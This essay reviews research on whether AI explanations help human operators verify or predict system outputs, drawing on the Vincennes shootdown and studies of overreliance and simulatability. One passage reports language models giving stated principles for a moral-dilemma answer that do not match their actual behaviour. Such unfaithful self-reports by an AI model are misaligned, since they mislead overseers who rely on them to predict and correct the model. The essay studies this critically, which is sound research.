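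A dog's behavior also warns its handler. Wood may not know what Buddy is thinking, but Buddy sniffs before he eats, which gives Wood time to reach for the leash. An AI system gives no such warning unless its designers put one on the screen. To anticipate its actions as Wood anticipates Buddy's, a handler would need to see what the system is tracking, what it is about to do or how unsure it is. The live displays that the National Academies committee described would show roughly this. The analogy therefore supports Wood's doubts about detailed reasons, but it also supports transparency.

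Copies of the same program are far more alike than two dogs are, so if one handler discovers that a system mistakes umbrellas for rifles, the armed force can warn everyone who uses that version. Written guidance should therefore be more useful for software than for dogs, and a handler's bond with one particular system should matter less than a bond with one particular dog.

The same uniformity makes updates riskier. A dog usually changes gradually enough for its handler to keep up, but a new version of a program can leave every handler with outdated instincts at once. Wood's argument does not cover updates between missions. Experiments can show how quickly people learn a system from experience and what feedback they need.

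### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter. Wood treats the disaster as a failure of teaming. The ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle, and Wood thinks better communication between the people involved, not better explanations of the system, would have prevented the attack.

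The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports part of this reading. It found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that its data showed the airliner climbing throughout its seven-minute flight. Yet about 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending. The captain's adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of them. The investigators suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend the evidence to fit the event they expect.

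But close teamwork did not protect the *Vincennes*. The adviser had served on the ship for five years and said afterwards that the colleagues making the reports had proved reliable, adding "I had no reason to doubt them." The crew did not put too much faith in the machine, either. The investigators thought the ship might not have fired if the captain had relied only on the system's own data.

Wood's reading better fits what happened on another ship, the nearby USS *Sides*. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that the ship's captain correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* a better picture. He was overconfident in a system, but he also failed to communicate.

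The inquiry also found serious problems with the displays. The captain and senior officers worked mainly from four 42-inch-square screens, which could show an aircraft's course, speed and identity but not its altitude in real time. Officers had to read the altitude from a small readout on an individual console. The investigators recommended redesigning the large screens to show altitude. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted them to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", so that commanders would not have to keep looking between displays.

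It is unclear whether this would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that correct altitude information alone would have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying towards the ship, had not answered warnings and had taken off from an airfield that the military also used. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

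A poor interface probably also contributed to the mistaken identification. Warships can send a signal that makes an aircraft's transponder reply with a code. On the *Vincennes*, the symbol for a selected aircraft moved with the aircraft on the screen, but the area from which the equipment accepted replies stayed fixed until the operator moved it by hand. The operator left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code that the operator attributed to the airliner. A clearer display would have shown where the reply came from, and a better-trained operator might have known to move the area. The investigators recommended reviewing operator training and exploring a way to make the area follow the selected aircraft.

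The Naval History and Heritage Command traces the report of a descent to the interface too. By its account, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigators did not give this explanation and concluded that the data link had not confused two tracks. But their timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds shortly before the missiles were fired, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. If the later account is right, the crew's answer was accurate for the jet, but the captain took it to describe the airliner because nothing had alerted him to the change of number.

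The case therefore supports a particular kind of transparency at least as well as it supports teaming. The crew needed to see plain facts such as altitude, the source of a signal and a changed number. A heatmap or a written account of the system's reasoning would have been one more thing to read in the few minutes they had.

In response, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the devices that show information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Navy researchers later built a prototype display to help officers make decisions under stress. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues describe a design meant to help officers recognise familiar situations and work out explanations for unfamiliar ones.

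## The case that explanations help only when operators can check them

The captain's adviser on the *Vincennes* could have checked the reported descent by reading a number on a console, but passed the report on instead. Some researchers think an explanation helps only if it makes this kind of check possible, so that people can find out with reasonable effort whether an output is right. Otherwise, they argue, people will probably ignore the explanation or treat it as one more reason to trust the system. They therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether explanations in general help or mislead people.

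### Why people skip the check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, not an unavoidable bias. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. People weigh the effort of each option, often without noticing, against what they gain by being right. This could explain why many experiments found no benefit from explanations. If an AI answers a question about a long passage, reading its explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage, so people have little reason to use the explanation.

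Vasconcelos and colleagues give this account in words, but a simple model shows what follows from it. Suppose a right answer is worth *B*, solving the task alone costs effort *s*, checking the AI's answer costs *v*, and the AI is wrong with probability *e*. Suppose also that a check always reveals an error, and that the person then solves the task. The three options are worth:

- accept the answer: (1 − *e*)*B*
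- check it: *B* − *v* − *es*
- solve the task alone: *B* − *s*

Checking is the best option only if *v* is smaller than both *e*(*B* − *s*) and (1 − *e*)*s*. An explanation can make checking the best option by lowering *v*. If the task is easy, *s* is already small, so checking can save little effort.

The model also implies, awkwardly for supervision, that people will check a very reliable system only if checking takes almost no effort or the stakes are very high. Suppose a right answer pays 50 cents, solving the task takes effort worth 20 cents, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. Checking then beats blind acceptance if it takes effort worth less than 6 cents. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that threshold falls to 0.3 cents.

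### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

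The first study used mazes of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares. The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so the results only partly supported the account.

In the second study, new participants read the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They overrelied on the AI more than people who saw highlights, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is modest evidence against the idea that any explanation, even a useless one, makes people trust an AI more.

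The researchers then made errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice when they can see it is bad.

People also overrelied less when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for written directions.

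The mazes were an unusually favorable test of explanations, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. Few real systems offer that. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that people can check much more easily than they can do the task by hand, and suggested that the field may need to build some.

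### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare a good explanation to the solution of a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. It can take extremely long to work out whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find.

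Most feature attributions do not let an operator check the system's answer, because they show what influenced the answer and not whether it is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the AI, but a reader has to read the rest of the review to discover the mistake. If an AI instead says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at once. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format alone does not determine whether an explanation can be checked.

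A heatmap can still expose a glaring flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps in practice. Systems often give wrong answers for plausible reasons, so the explanation reveals no problem. They can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and a person who then rejects the answer makes a mistake. Someone who correctly rejects a wrong answer still has to solve the problem from scratch. For some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no information available at the time can show whether the answer is right.

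Fok and Weld support this argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

Such a perfect split is a little suspicious. Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, and they counted some written rationales as verifiable and others as unverifiable. The test would be stronger if independent judges rated how checkable each explanation was before seeing any results.

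### Easy decisions and hard ones

A finding by Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, at first seems to contradict the maze experiments. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half the participants also saw LIME highlights of the words that had most influenced the suggestion. Each participant received AI advice on 19 biographies, and it was wrong on five.

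The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a share *a* of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty was

1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

This score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. For example, a biography on which 84% agree scores 0.2, and one on which 50% agree scores about 0.63.

Explanations made people less likely to agree with the AI's wrong answers when the decision was easy. The benefit shrank as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones people who saw explanations agreed with the wrong answers slightly more often than people who didn't. The overall trend was statistically significant for agreement but not for accuracy, and the differences within the easy, medium and hard groups were too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own. When the AI was wrong, people did worse with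 its advice than without it at every level of difficulty, whether or not they saw explanations.

The two sets of experiments are consistent because they made tasks hard in different ways. A large maze takes much effort to solve, but it has one right answer, and a highlighted path makes that answer easy to check. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but several professions seem plausible, and knowing which words the AI relied on does not tell the reader which is correct.

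| Task | Explanation | What a person needs to check the answer | Overreliance compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Highlighted path | Very little, with or without the path | No detectable change |
| Large maze | Highlighted path | To look for a crossed wall | Lower |
| Large maze | Written directions | To trace every step on the maze | No detectable change |
| Clear biography | Highlighted words | To know the profession already | Lower |
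| Ambiguous biography | Highlighted words | Knowledge that the highlights do not supply | No reduction |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind suit large volumes of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. A moderator who could judge any single post but has thousands to supervise might use highlights to spot the system's mistakes. For harder work such as medical diagnosis, they suggest giving people information about the problem, such as relevant medical literature, instead of explaining how the model works.

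### Making people think first

People may not check an answer even when they can. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change this with cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's quick judgments so that they think a decision through. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI was right about the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time.

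In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. One cognitive forcing design hid them until the person clicked a button, another made people choose before seeing them, and a third made people wait 30 seconds. The results of these three designs did not differ significantly, so the researchers mostly reported them together.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
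|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. It did not significantly improve accuracy across all meals. The averages imply that accuracy fell by roughly five points when the AI was right, which nearly cancelled out the gain.

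The errors in this experiment were also fairly easy to check. The AI made mistakes when it failed to recognise an ingredient, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared this list with the photograph could notice that it left out the rice, for example. Cognitive forcing therefore got more people to use knowledge and evidence they already had, but it could not have done much for someone who didn't know which foods contain carbohydrates.

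People rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses a system by asking its operators which they prefer could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among people high in this trait, cognitive forcing raised the share who got the whole answer right, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% among the keen thinkers and from 9% to 26% among the rest, so the worry that cognitive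 forcing helps only keen thinkers seems overstated. It was the keen thinkers who trusted and liked the cognitive forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

### When the operator cannot check

One weakness of this position is that people most need help with decisions they cannot check. A radiologist can dismiss a silly heatmap on a clear scan but wants help with an unclear one. Other operators could check an answer but don't have time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to study feature attributions for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. So even if this position is correct, critics such as Wood are largely right in practice about hard or hurried decisions, at least when the explanations are feature attributions.

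Better language models may not solve the problem either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's written reasons for its answer help readers judge whether the answer is right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that are easy and hard to judge without the reasons. Someone who accepts every answer therefore scores only 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasons.

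Language models made most of the judgments in that study, and the strongest models whose reasons they judged, such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the best available. In a small check, 19 students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly without the model's reasons and 80.9% with them. Rewriting the reasons in a clearer style did not reliably help, and neither did making the model sound less sure when it was less confident. Outside information did help, both when it pointed out where the model's other attempts at a mathematics problem disagreed and when it came from a stronger model checking each claim in an answer to a factual question.

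One possible reply to the critics is that an operator who cannot verify a whole answer may still be able to verify one step or source. For example, a doctor may be unable to confirm a diagnosis but can check whether the guideline the AI cites recommends the treatment. Fok and Weld expect that a path covering 90% of a maze would still save people enough effort to be useful, though they did not test this.

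Some evidence from language models supports the reply. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies were associated with less overreliance. But people may not read the sources. *Show me the evidence* describes an earlier study in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so much of the sources' effect may have come from simply seeing a reputable name.

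Easier access to the documents seems to help. When *Show me the evidence* put them one click away on the same screen, its 208 participants consistently used them to judge the AI's verdicts. Participants used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that people checked AI answers faster, and no less accurately, when shown either retrieved passages or written explanations. But the written explanations also made people rely more on answers that combined information from several places, which a single passage is least likely to settle.

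A partial check is also better at exposing a wrong answer than at confirming a right one. If a source doesn't contain what the AI claims it does, operators have good reason to reject the answer, but the AI can still draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine source. If operators treat one successful check as approval of the whole answer, the check could add to their false security.

### Checking this output and predicting the next

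The maze experiments show that a person can verify an AI's outputs without being able to predict its errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors over mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants would not notice a pattern. A person who saw the path turn blue could catch every error and still not know which maze the AI would get wrong next.

Operators can also predict failures without verifying each output. Fok and Weld mention experienced photographers who know that a camera's automatic exposure often fails in snow and override it there. The explanations that exposed the wolf classifier's reliance on snow provided the same kind of knowledge, although they could not prove which animal was in a photograph.

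Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, where they consider faithfulness largely irrelevant because an unfaithful explanation can still contain a proof that the answer is right. But they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do over time. Their argument therefore counts against using heatmaps to catch a current error, but leaves open whether heatmaps help people foresee later ones. When a weapon operates with humans off the loop, heatmaps can help only by letting people foresee its errors, because no one is checking each decision.

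Researchers can test how well people anticipate a system's behavior by asking them to predict its outputs, but Buçinca and colleagues warn that such tests may make explanations look more useful than they are. Predicting what an AI will do requires attention to the AI, but someone making a decision may hardly look at the explanation.

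## Whether explanations improve predictions or only confidence in them

Asking people to predict a system's outputs is the most direct test of whether explanations help them anticipate its behavior, though it may make explanations look more useful than they are. The test has two common forms. In a forward simulation test, people see a new input and predict the system's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input.

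In a forward test of the restaurant-review program, a person might predict how it will label "I expected it to be better." In a counterfactual test, the person might see that the program labelled "Wasn't good..." positive, then predict how it would label "Wasn't awful..." Most English speakers would guess positive, but someone who had worked out that the program ignores negation would correctly guess negative.

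An explanation can spoil a forward test by revealing the answer. Anyone who reads "The reviewer's tone is favourable overall" can tell that the label was positive without learning anything about how the program works. Poché and colleagues avoided this by showing explanations only with practice cases. Their design is also closer to an operator's situation, because an operator has to predict the next output before there is anything to explain.

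Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used both forms of the test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), and later studies borrowed their method of comparing people's predictions before and after they see explanations. Hase and Bansal also asked people whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". According to Schuff and colleagues, these ratings did not predict how accurately people could simulate the system. A developer who only asks users whether an explanation is good could therefore choose one that does not help users predict the system's next output.

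### Measuring the gain

Accuracy with explanations means little by itself, because people can often predict a system fairly well without them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

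Suppose people predict 75% of outputs correctly without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.20, so explanations remove a fifth of the errors. A gain of 0 means explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

The measure can make a small change look large. A rise from 95% to 96% also gives 0.20, though it means only one more correct prediction in a hundred. The measure also shows only the net change. In the example above, explanations might have corrected 5 errors in every 100 predictions and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused 10. The second case would be much worse for an operator, because the explanations would give them a reason to believe the 10 new errors.

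Explanations may help people predict a system's outputs more accurately without helping them foresee its failures, since all of the improvement could come from cases the system gets right. Poché and colleagues recommend testing people on extra cases that the system gets wrong, which would make the test more relevant to supervision.

### Language models predicting language models

Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 that newer models have since replaced. Each model answered yes-or-no questions and explained its answers. One such question was whether a patient had heart disease, based on a record of the patient's age, symptoms and cholesterol level. The researchers then picked another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five language models predicted the original model's answer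 for this second record, once without the explanation of its first answer and once with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

Explanations improved the predictors' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalized gain of 11% to 37%). This is strong evidence that self-explanations contain information about what a model will do in similar cases.

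Another model could supply most of that information. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family, such as Claude instead of GPT-5, that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models, for example. In every family, explanations from other families provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Presumably, a capable model can infer which features matter in diagnosing heart disease, and other models often rely on the same features.

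Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with smaller models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised a predictor's accuracy by 24.0 points on that model's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers. A large gain does not prove that an explanation describes what happened inside the model, though an operator who only wants better predictions may not care where the information comes from.

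In Hong and Roth's experiment, the form of the explanation mattered more than its source. Naming the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Justifications that the model wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Feature attributions that another language model had turned into fluent prose added about 2 points.

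Explanations can also mislead predictors. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. A very small model had the highest rate, but GPT-5.2's was still 7.7%. Asking several readers instead of one would not have exposed these explanations, because the predictors all agreed.

One of GPT-5.2's misleading explanations concerned a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

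Average gains across the seven datasets ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for questions about diabetes. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations gave no detectable help or made predictions worse. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. But the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model, compared with the 35.6% they measured.

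Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain may not offer enough assurance where safety is critical. The study shows that explanations contain useful information, but because all the predictors were language models, it can't show that people would notice that information or use it correctly.

### More confidence without better predictions

Even language models do not always benefit from explanations. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied a program that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned feature attributions for each forecast into short written explanations and also played the non-expert readers. The readers could always see the attributions, so the comparisons below show what the written explanations added.

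| Task for the reader | Correct without written explanation | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict whether a change in the inputs will raise or lower the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the size of an error after studying five past cases, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal forecast is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
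| Recognise that a forecast from tampered inputs is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The readers judged errors poorly with or without explanations. They had to sort the errors into four sizes, and 29 of the 60 forecasts had a "medium" error. A reader who always answered "medium" would have been right 48% of the time, which is better than either result in the first row.

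The third row is relevant to the National Academies committee's view that explanations work mainly as training. Readers who had seen explanations with the five past cases did slightly better on the next case, but the true effect could be anything from a large benefit to a small harm.

Lukassen and colleagues also gave some readers an explanation of a different week's forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no written explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that text raised confidence whatever its content. That fits the experiments on empty explanations, but the evidence here is thin. The increases were only about a tenth of a point, and the one for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. In another experiment, the researchers again compared no written explanation with the right one and found no significant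 increase in confidence.

The result for tampered inputs is more worrying. The researchers changed the record of past electricity use so that it no longer suited the season, for example by making winter use look unusually low. The explanations presented the resulting forecasts as sensible, and the readers caught half as many of them.

Lukassen and colleagues describe this as false reassurance. Their estimates suggest that readers were no worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Explanations roughly tripled the odds that a reader would call a forecast reliable, whether or not it was. This helped slightly with normal forecasts, which readers nearly always accepted anyway, and did much more damage with tampered ones. An operator who became more trusting in this way would seem to do well in routine use but fail when something unusual happened.

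### A test with people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a counterfactual test to 28 volunteers. All were students, and most used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question with the answer from GPT-4, now a very old model, and predicted its answer to a follow-up question. For example, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the answer was no. A follow-up might ask whether the Oscars would work if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The volunteers first made predictions without explanations and then, in a second phase, with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

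Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 0.05. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The rise in accuracy is too small to tell apart from chance. Each phase produced 700 predictions, so two percentage points amount to about 14 more correct ones. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

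or 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval would therefore run from about −3 to +7 points, so the explanations may have helped modestly or done slight harm.

This calculation is rough because each volunteer made many predictions, so the predictions were not independent, which usually makes a result less certain. If the volunteers answered the same questions in both phases, the result could be more certain, but a net improvement of 14 would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 answers changed. Hong and Roth report no significance test.

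Chance is much less likely to account for the rise in confidence. Even if the ratings were as spread out as a five-point scale allows, an increase of 1.17 points would be about eleven standard errors by the same rough method. But the explanations may not have caused the whole rise. The volunteers always saw them in the second phase, after they had practised the task, and people often feel surer the second time they do something. Hong and Roth could have separated the two effects by letting half the volunteers start with explanations.

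The rise also doesn't prove that the volunteers became overconfident. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being right, so we can't tell whether it was too high for people who were right 63% of the time. They might even have been underconfident at first. To measure calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), researchers would need to ask for something like a percentage. People who said they were 90% sure but were right 63% of the time would clearly be overconfident.

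Despite these problems, the study gives the critics some support. Confidence increased by more than a quarter of the scale's range, while accuracy probably improved by a few points at most. If explanations caused even half of the increase in confidence, they still raised it far more than they improved accuracy.

The volunteers' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of follow-up question. When it only added relevant facts to the original question, they were right 76% of the time before explanations and 82% after. When it overturned an assumption, as in the question about modified Oscars, they were right 36% of the time before and 40% after, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. With only 100 predictions of each kind per phase, the changes of six and four points mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of question is large.

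Hong and Roth also asked volunteers to write down their reasons, which help show why explanations often failed. One volunteer noticed that an explanation depended on "if all conditions align", but the follow-up question had changed a condition and the explanation didn't indicate what GPT-4 would do then. Another read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. Supporters expect explanations to work this way, but an operator cannot know in advance whether the stated criterion will cover the next case.

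### What makes a system feel predictable

Schuff and colleagues avoided the problem of a fixed order by giving each type of explanation to different groups of 25 people. Some groups saw the restaurant-review program's outputs with heatmaps, some with bar charts and some with no explanation. Half of these groups could also type in their own sentences and see how the program labelled them. Two more groups saw a version of the program with random noise in its word scores, without explanations.

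Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, without detectably improving people's predictions. Schuff and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which format was misleading. Heatmaps may have given people false security, or bar charts may have made them less confident than they should have been. Earlier research found that people tend to misread bar charts, treating values inside a bar as more likely than values just above it, so people shown bar charts might have underestimated the importance of some words.

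Some evidence suggests that the bar charts were the problem. People who saw them but could not try their own sentences gave detectably different ratings from people who saw no explanation, and Schuff and colleagues report no such difference for heatmaps. If the bar charts were the problem, the experiment does not show that explanations make a system feel more predictable than it would with no explanation.

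Trust followed a different pattern, with people trusting the program less when they saw heatmaps than when they saw bar charts or nothing. Perhaps the heatmaps showed how crude the program was, which would make it feel easier to predict but less trustworthy. After the researchers accounted for other factors, people who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately. Asking operators only whether they trust a system could therefore be a poor way to measure how well they can predict what it will do.

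The random noise made people's predictions worse, but the program did not seem less predictable to them, even though two sentences appeared twice among the twenty examples and could receive a different label the second time.

In another experiment, Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. These participants did give lower ratings to less predictable versions of the program. They had no prior opinion about whether a blue circle belongs in class A, whereas people can judge for themselves whether a restaurant review sounds positive. The researchers suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook it for an understanding of the program.

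If they are right, expertise could make false security worse. A radiologist who easily recognises a tumour may expect an AI system to recognise it too, without having learned anything about the system. The experiment does not test this directly, but the possibility is a good reason to study operators who know their subject well.

The study was too simple to show that the effects would be the same size for opaque models, riskier decisions or longer use, and Schuff and colleagues do not claim this. With 25 people in each group, they could also have missed a moderate effect of explanations on accuracy. Nobody saw explanations of the noisy program, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped people notice the randomness.

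### Whether language models can stand in for people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth tested both people and language models, which allows a rough comparison. In their study with volunteers, explanations of GPT-4's answers seemed to help language models far more than people. GPT-4.1, the stronger predictor, improved its accuracy by about 17 points on average across question types.

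Part of that difference comes from the scoring. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to choose yes or no. Explanations made GPT-4.1 decline less often. If each refusal were scored as a coin toss, its average gain would fall to about 9 points. That is still more than the volunteers' 2 points, but much of GPT-4.1's apparent improvement in prediction came from guessing more often.

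The models' predictions did not closely match the volunteers' either. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as a person about 57% of the time, and the weaker GPT-3.5 about 60%. Random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time. The stronger model was no better as a stand-in for human readers.

Language models may also ignore the explanations. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues had models predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and short biographies. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet several predictors scored above 0.7 on some datasets after seeing only the task description and label names, with no examples or explanations.

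To score 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Many of the texts the classifier got wrong were apparently hard for the predictors too. Explanations added little to the predictors' scores, and good and bad explanations could lead to equal scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed only academic words, such as "Professor" and "Faculty", as evidence against "dentist". Predictors averaged 0.712 with either method.

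One way to prevent this shortcut is to replace the label names with codes such as "Class_0", so that predictors have to learn what each code means. But Poché and colleagues found that the highest scores then went to a fake explanation that revealed which name each code stood for, though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

These results do not prove that language models ignore explanations. The explanations may have added little to what the models already knew. Explanations made a clearer difference on the harder task of distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues also used fairly small models that did not reason before answering, and larger ones might make better use of an explanation.

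They also do not overturn Mayne and colleagues' findings. The normalized gain subtracts predictors' performance without explanations, so a tendency to make the same errors cannot produce a gain by itself. If some predictors ignored the explanations, the results may even understate how much useful information the explanations contained. The figures are harder to apply to people. A language model does not get tired or skip the second half of an explanation, and it may have learned from much the same text as the model it is predicting. People may take different shortcuts, such as assuming that the system will interpret a review the way they do.

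Researchers still use such stand-ins. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) describes training a predictor with the same architecture as the model it has to predict, which seems especially likely to lead it to make the same errors as that model. The paper justifies this by citing a correlation between such predictors' scores and people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. But if those evaluations are ratings like the ones Hase and Bansal collected, they are a poor guide to whether people can predict what a system will do.

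## Whether explanations reveal the real causes of failure

An explanation can improve an operator's predictions on average and still be useless when the system goes wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog. One is supposed to show the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, but they look almost identical. Each shows which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used that part to choose a label.

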